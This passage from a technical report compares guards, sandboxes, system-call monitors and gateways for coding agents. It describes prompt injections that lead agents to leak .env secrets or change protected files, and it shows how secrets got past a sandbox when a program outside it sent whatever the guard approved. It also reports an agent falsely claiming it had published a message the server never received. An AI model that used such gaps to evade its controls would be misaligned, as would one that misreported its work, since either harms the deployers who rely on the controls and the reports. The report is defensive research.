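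Tether can't always track what a program does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second. A search through the whole disk opens many files, so it can raise the agent's label even if it finds nothing secret. Tether's state covers labels and privileges but not successful test runs, so rule 2 would need an extension.

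Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for instance, that under their policy Secret data never reaches an outside host, however many steps the agent takes. The proof covers Tether's description of events, such as "copy" and "upload", but not the software that derives this description from system calls. To find faults in that software, the researchers generated test programs and had a model attack the system on ten tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time at first, and none succeeded after two rounds of repairs.

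### Tether's results and their scope

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do system administration or software work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5. In one version, they also gave auto mode the text of Tether's policy.

| Check | Harmful runs stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs interrupted (of 1,590) |
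| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The last column counts whole runs, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of 0.4%, which counts individual harmless commands. Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour wasn't visible in the command. With Tether's policy, it interrupted slightly less harmless work than Tether did, but it applied the list of permitted destinations inconsistently.

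The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judgment about content, such as whether a change to permitted code is malicious. In a further 36.3% of runs in the first benchmark and 71.5% in the second, the agent used background processes or databases. Tether can detect and forbid these, but it can't yet follow data through them. Forbidding databases would make the agent much less useful to a developer whose project needs one.

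The researchers also repeatedly ran the policy on traces from the benchmarks and revised it until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so results on unfamiliar projects will probably be worse. The test replayed recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether agents recover after a refusal, which made a big difference in ActPlane's experiment.

The tracing tool slowed the experiments significantly. Tether also decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in the benchmarks, so it isn't ready for everyday use.

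### A temporal policy without measurements

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another set of fixed rules for system calls. They assume that an agent will sooner or later turn malicious. Their policies assign separate permissions to the agent, the scripts it downloads and the monitor that watches both. A script may never have more permissions than the agent. A policy can also let the agent log in to a service by referring to a password without reading it into its context.

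An agent's permissions can change over time. For example, one rule permanently forbids an agent from sending data out once it has read a sensitive file, as in Schneider's example of a monitor. A solver (a program that tests logical formulas) can detect some mistakes in a policy before it takes effect, such as a script having more permissions than its agent.

ClawLess would enforce its policies with gVisor and eBPF. The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks the system stops or how much work it disrupts. Its sample code attaches to a tracepoint, a type of kernel hook that ActPlane uses to observe operations and kill processes. The code doesn't show how the system refuses a forbidden call in time.

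### When a model judges system calls

AgentBouncer also refuses system calls before the kernel performs them, but a language model makes the difficult decisions. For each new request, the model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the operation, such as deleting a file. It refuses any operation it judges unsafe, and it has to be more confident that an operation is safe if the task doesn't clearly require it.

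Asking a model about every system call would be far too slow. A normal coding task required about 28,167 decisions, and a list of 60 fixed permissions handled 96.7% of them. Stored answers handled nearly all the rest, leaving the model with 7.8 decisions per task. Most decisions are therefore deterministic, but those left to the model include the unfamiliar requests where an attack is most likely to appear.

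Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, which combine 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. They also ran 85 tasks without an attack to see how much ordinary work each defence blocked.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
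| AgentSpec: fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard: a model that checks the initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard: a model that checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift: a model that compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel: a model that reviews events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0.0% | 8.2% |

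With only 85 tasks, differences of a few points in the last column mean little. Llama Guard, when checking each tool call, stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSpec stopped many attacks with a broad rule against starting Python, which also kept the agent from running tests.

The last row shows that this particular list of 60 permissions isn't enough by itself. The list left out writing to the project, which any ordinary sandbox for a coding agent would allow, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules at the operating system make an agent useless. The experiment also didn't include a well-configured sandbox or ActPlane, so it doesn't show how AgentBouncer would compare with either.

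AgentBouncer refused something harmless in 3.4% of legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result. Many programs can continue after one refused operation. For example, a command that lists files may try to look up the owners' names, and if it can't, it prints their numbers instead. Killing the program instead of refusing the lookup would have lost the list. After the tool finishes, AgentBouncer also tells the agent what it refused, but Joos and Pradel didn't test the system without these messages.

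Attackers can still manipulate the model. When they could add text to the user's task, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.1% for the other two routes. Most of the successful attacks took actions that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In one category, writing malicious code to the shell's startup file, the model's input identified the file the program was trying to change but not what it would write there.

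AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent in model costs to the average task, which had taken about a minute without it. The delay is acceptable for an agent that works unattended, but a developer waiting for each answer will notice it.

AgentBouncer also differs from ActPlane in purpose. Joos and Pradel designed it to prevent harm, and they exclude departures from the task that do no direct damage. That would normally exclude an untested commit, so a team that wants to enforce rule 2 still has to write the rule for a check that records whether the tests passed.

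## Combining the layers

No single layer can enforce all five rules, so most deployments need several. If a hook misses one forbidden action in ten and a sandbox also misses one in ten, the two together might seem to miss only one in a hundred. But the real figure depends on how often the sandbox fails on the actions that the hook has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(hook misses) × P(sandbox misses | hook misses)

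The last factor is one in ten only if the hook and the sandbox fail independently. If the sandbox makes an exception for every action the hook approves, the factor is 1, and the sandbox adds no protection when the hook wrongly approves an action. Deployers have good reason to make such exceptions because a strict sandbox also blocks useful work.

### Five configurations of one agent

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a combination with an exception of this kind. Their coding agent did small jobs in a project, and some jobs included uploading a report to an approved service. In the attacks, a project file or tool result contained instructions to do something outside the job, such as sending the contents of .env or changing a protected file. The policy let the agent read .env but forbade sending out the secret in it, much like rule 3.

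They compared five configurations:

- No control.
- A guard only. It applied fixed rules to each tool call before it ran. For web requests, the rules tested the destination but not the payload, i.e. the content of the request.
- A sandbox only, with no network access and with protected files read-only.
- The guard and the sandbox with host delivery. If the guard approved a web request, a program outside the sandbox sent it.
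- The same combination with a payload check, which refused any web request that contained a complete line from .env.

For each run, the researchers put a new random token in .env, started two local servers to receive requests, and saved a copy of the project. Afterwards they searched the received requests for the token and compared the project's files with the saved copy. They counted a run as harmful if the token had reached either server, if the agent had contacted the unapproved one, or if a protected file had changed. They did not use the controls' own logs to decide this.

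The first cohort had 7 attack tasks and 4 harmless ones, and a larger cohort had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Each task ran twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 110 runs in the first cohort and 300 in the larger one.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs (110-run cohort) | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful attack runs (300-run cohort) | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
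| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with host delivery | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with host delivery and payload check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone had no harmful runs, but every harmless task that needed an upload failed. Host delivery restored all the uploads but also delivered secrets. In the larger cohort, the agent with only the guard disclosed the secret four times and changed a protected file twice. Adding the sandbox prevented the file changes but not the disclosures, because the program outside the sandbox sent whatever the guard had approved.

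Approving a request's destination therefore doesn't mean that its content is acceptable. The guard had received the content of each request, so a better rule at the same enforcement point could have checked it.

In the first cohort, all 70 attack runs passed the test for the user's own task, including the 11 that caused harm, so a user would have had little reason to notice anything wrong.

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and had already used them in earlier work. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences, and the agent was always the same small local model from Google's Gemma family. The configurations with a sandbox also included a few checks in the harness, so their results can't be attributed to the operating system alone. The counts are good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but not of how often it happens in practice.

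### What a payload check adds

The check for complete lines stopped every disclosure in the first cohort without blocking any harmless uploads. But a check that searches for known text covers only the forms its developers thought of, and in the larger cohort this one missed one attack in both repeats because the secret arrived without the rest of its line.

In a separate test with 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa tried a blunter rule, similar to Schneider's monitor. Once the agent tried to read a named sensitive file, the harness refused all further web requests and shell commands. No attack caused harm under this rule, but the harness also refused all ten requests and commands that the agent attempted in harmless tasks after reading the file.

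They also tried the opposite approach, specifying what may leave. For one status message to one service, they allowed only four exact texts. This stopped both attack runs, but it also stopped both harmless uploads, which had the correct content but the wrong line-break format. With a revised version that accepted several formats, both harmless uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed.

The researchers designed the revision after examining the failures, and it covers one fixed message. It suggests that a payload check works best when the permitted message is narrow. An agent can leak little through a tool's "status" field that accepts three values, but it can put almost anything in a free-text report.

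### The confused deputy

Singh and Srinivasa describe the failure as a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a trusted component that acts for a requester and misuses powers the requester lacks. In their experiment, the agent had no network access, but the program outside the sandbox did. Although the injected text couldn't alter that program, it could change what the agent asked the program to send.

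Cowork's first proxy had the same weakness when it let files leave through an approved domain. Other components around an agent can become deputies too. A gateway that holds the payment credential can refund the wrong customer if it accepts any order number the agent supplies. A local tool server may read files that the sandbox hides from the agent. A build service with deployment keys the agent has never held may run a script that the agent committed.

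Keeping credentials away from the agent is still a good idea, but whichever component holds a credential becomes a deputy. Deployers can find these components by listing everything that has a credential, a network route or file access that the agent lacks. For each one, they should identify which parts of a request the agent can fill in and make sure a check covers all of them.

Injected text can also mislead a person who approves requests. If an agent asks for approval of a $600 refund and writes the explanation itself, injected text may have shaped that explanation. The approval screen should therefore show the order and the amount from the company's own records.

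### The same test with ready-made tools

In a follow-up with 80 runs, Singh and Srinivasa replaced their own guard and sandbox with two existing products. SafeAgents scans the tool calls in the model's replies and passes some of the calls it flags to a judge, a language model that decides whether to block them. In this test, the same local model served as both agent and judge. NVIDIA's OpenShell provided the sandbox. The researchers still used their own program for host delivery, so the results don't reveal a flaw in either product.

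| Configuration | Harmful runs among valid attack runs | Invalid attack runs | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 of 12 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, without host delivery | 0 of 9 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with host delivery | 2 of 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The pattern is the same, but the invalid runs make the numbers less certain. If all of them had been harmful, the figures would be 8 of 12 for SafeAgents, 3 of 12 for both products without host delivery, and 7 of 12 with host delivery.

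In the invalid runs, the judge failed to return a readable verdict and SafeAgents blocked the call. When the researchers replayed the judge's calls, the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing its answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it returned a verdict every time. Failing closed kept these calls from running, but it also made the judge's failures look like decisions to block. The two disclosures under host delivery had a different cause, since those calls never reached the judge.

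### How OpenShell combines its layers

OpenShell, which was already in use by May 2026, is now part of a larger safety platform that NVIDIA announced on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes the platform as a response to reports from AI companies that agents had broken out of their test environments. OpenShell uses the name "gateway" for the component that manages the sandboxes and their policies. A separate component, the supervisor, acts as a gateway in the sense used so far in this report.

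Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, explain how the parts fit together, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell* adds details about the supervisor. When a script in the sandbox tries to contact a server, the request goes through these steps:

1. A small process called the broker, which started the agent and has no special privileges, traps the script's socket call (the system call for a network connection) with seccomp. It forwards the call to the supervisor.
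2. The supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox, compares the request with the policy. For web and MCP traffic that the deployer has configured, it can permit reading from a service and refuse writing to it.
3. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection itself and relays the data.

The broker also uses Landlock to limit which files the agent and its child processes can reach. An outer network fence around the whole sandbox blocks every route except the one to the supervisor, so even a program that escaped the broker's control could reach only the supervisor over the network.

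The fence can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, but it ensures that every connection reaches the supervisor, which has more information to judge requests.

The supervisor's location has changed. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described it as running inside each sandbox, where an agent that took control of the sandbox might also have interfered with it. Abdollahi and colleagues separate the agent and the supervisor further by running them in different virtual machines, which the processor's hardware isolates from each other and from the host. On their test board, this cut network bandwidth by half or more, though they expect little effect on typical agent tasks. Even this design isn't guaranteed to prevent misuse of remote services that the policy permits.

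The supervisor can also become a confused deputy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that data can leave through every permitted endpoint. For ordinary web services, the guide's rules check a request's method and path but not its body, so they alone would not have stopped the disclosures in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment.

The guide dates from June 2026, before version 0.1.0, so some defaults may have changed. The supervisor logged violations of its detailed web rules but still forwarded the requests, unless the deployer set `enforcement` to `enforce`. If the deployer didn't specify a protocol for an endpoint, the supervisor checked only the host, port and program, not the requests themselves. If the kernel didn't support Landlock, the sandbox issued a warning and started without the file restrictions, unless the deployer set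 `compatibility` to `hard_requirement`, in which case it didn't start.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports on NVIDIA's own test of OpenShell. Agents tried for a total of nine hours to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. A fixed check in a lower layer thus caught the AI reviewer's one reported mistake. But the proposal was malformed, so it's unclear whether OpenShell would have rejected a well-formed one.

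### Assigning the five rules

For each rule, a deployer should put the deciding check at the lowest layer (the one closest to the effect) that can observe what the rule mentions. A higher layer should explain the rule so that the agent can choose a permitted alternative. If the deciding check is at the gateway, a network rule must block every other route.

| Rule | Where to decide | Where to explain | How to close other routes |
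| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Never push to main | Branch protection at the code host, or the gateway | Prompt and hook | Keep write credentials for the code host out of the sandbox |
| 2. Run the tests before committing | A hook, or an operating-system monitor such as ActPlane | Prompt and the hook's refusal | Merge only versions that have passed the tests |
| 3. Data read from .env must not reach the network | The operating system | Prompt and a deny rule for the file tools | Allow network traffic only to the gateway, and check payloads there |
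| 4. No refund of $500 or more without approval | The gateway | Prompt and the gateway's refusal | Block direct connections to the payment system and keep its credential in the gateway |
| 5. Explain your reasoning before making changes | The prompt | The prompt | None |

**Rule 1** refers to a branch, which the code host can identify but the operating system can't. If the code host protects the branch, the hook doesn't need a broad pattern that also blocks some harmless commands. It only needs to match the obvious cases and explain which branches the agent may use.

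**Rule 2** applies to files and programs on the agent's own machine. ActPlane covers commits inside scripts, but it's a research system, so most teams will need to use a hook, which will miss some indirect commits. The test requirement for merges can catch problems in those commits, but only if rule 1 is enforced, because an agent that can push straight to main doesn't have to merge.

**Rule 3** mentions a file and the network, and the operating system controls access to both. But an agent could still leak a key through actions the other rules allow. It could include the key in code it pushes to its own branch, or in a refund tool's comment field, if the tool has one. The safest approach is therefore to keep real secrets in the gateway and give the project a password that works only for a test database. Payload checks at the gateway are then a second defence. If the project held real secrets,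 rule 3 would depend on a check that missed secrets in Singh and Srinivasa's larger cohort.

**Rule 4** includes an amount, which the gateway receives as a number. Keeping the credential in the gateway also protects the payment system if somebody later loosens the network rule.

**Rule 5** stays in the prompt because it concerns only meaning.

If two layers check the same rule, they have to agree. Suppose the hook tells the agent to use branch names that begin with "agent/", but the gateway accepts only names that begin with "bot/". An agent that follows the hook's advice will be refused again, and may look for another way to publish its work. Teams should keep the permitted forms in one place and update both checks from there. The gateway should also explain its refusals, since agents in ActPlane's experiment complied far more often when they were given a reason.

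### Testing the assembled configuration

The layers can fail in combination even when each passes its own test, as happened with host delivery. A team should test the whole configuration by attempting forbidden actions where they can do no damage. That requires a disposable repository, the payment system's test mode, a .env file with a fake key, and a server that records everything it receives. The policy should apply the same rules to these as to the real systems.

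| Rule | Direct attempt | Indirect attempt | Should still work | Effect to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent pushes a test change to main | A script makes the same push | A push to the agent's own branch | The version of main on the server |
| 2 | The agent edits a file and commits without testing | A release script makes the commit | A commit after the tests pass | The project's history |
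| 3 | The agent puts the fake key in an upload | A test program reads .env and contacts the server | An upload of an ordinary report | The messages the server received |
| 4 | The agent requests a refund of $500 | A script contacts the test payment system | A refund of $450 | The refund records |

The team should first record the state of the repository, the files and the refund records. It should then run each attempt with the controls switched off, to confirm that the action works and that the measurement detects it. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks, an attempt to change a protected file, never succeeded even without controls, so they don't count its failures with controls on as evidence that any control prevented it.

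The team then switches the controls on, repeats the attempts and compares the results with the recorded state. If the model refuses a forbidden request, the layers below it are not tested, so the request should explain that this is an authorized test, and the tester should confirm that the agent made the attempt. For rule 2, a team that relies on a hook should expect the script's commit to succeed and then check that the code host blocks the merge.

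Logs and the agent's own reports aren't good enough evidence of what the agent did. When the list of exact texts blocked four uploads, the agent claimed each time that it had published the message, although the server had received nothing. Failing to notice a real leak is more dangerous. Anthropic points out that when injected text makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

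Records of effects can also be incomplete. In the 72-run test, the researchers' original search missed three disclosures that a later analysis found. Comparing each received message with the expected one and investigating any difference is safer than searching only for the fake key. Singh and Srinivasa also treat a run with missing records as unknown, which keeps a broken measurement from counting as a success.

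The next test is to break the checks one at a time. The team can stop the gateway, remove the hook's script or start the sandbox on a machine that doesn't support it, and then repeat the forbidden actions. If a forbidden action now succeeds, the disabled layer fails open and no layer below it blocks the action.

One attempt by each route on each type of computer is usually enough to test a fixed rule, but a check that uses a model needs many more. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 19% for 14 attempts, 8% for 36 and 1% for about 300. The attempts have to vary, because repeating one prompt tests only that prompt.

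The tests are worth repeating whenever somebody updates the harness or the policies, or adds a tool. A new tool may have its own credential and network access, which makes it another possible deputy that the existing rules don't cover.
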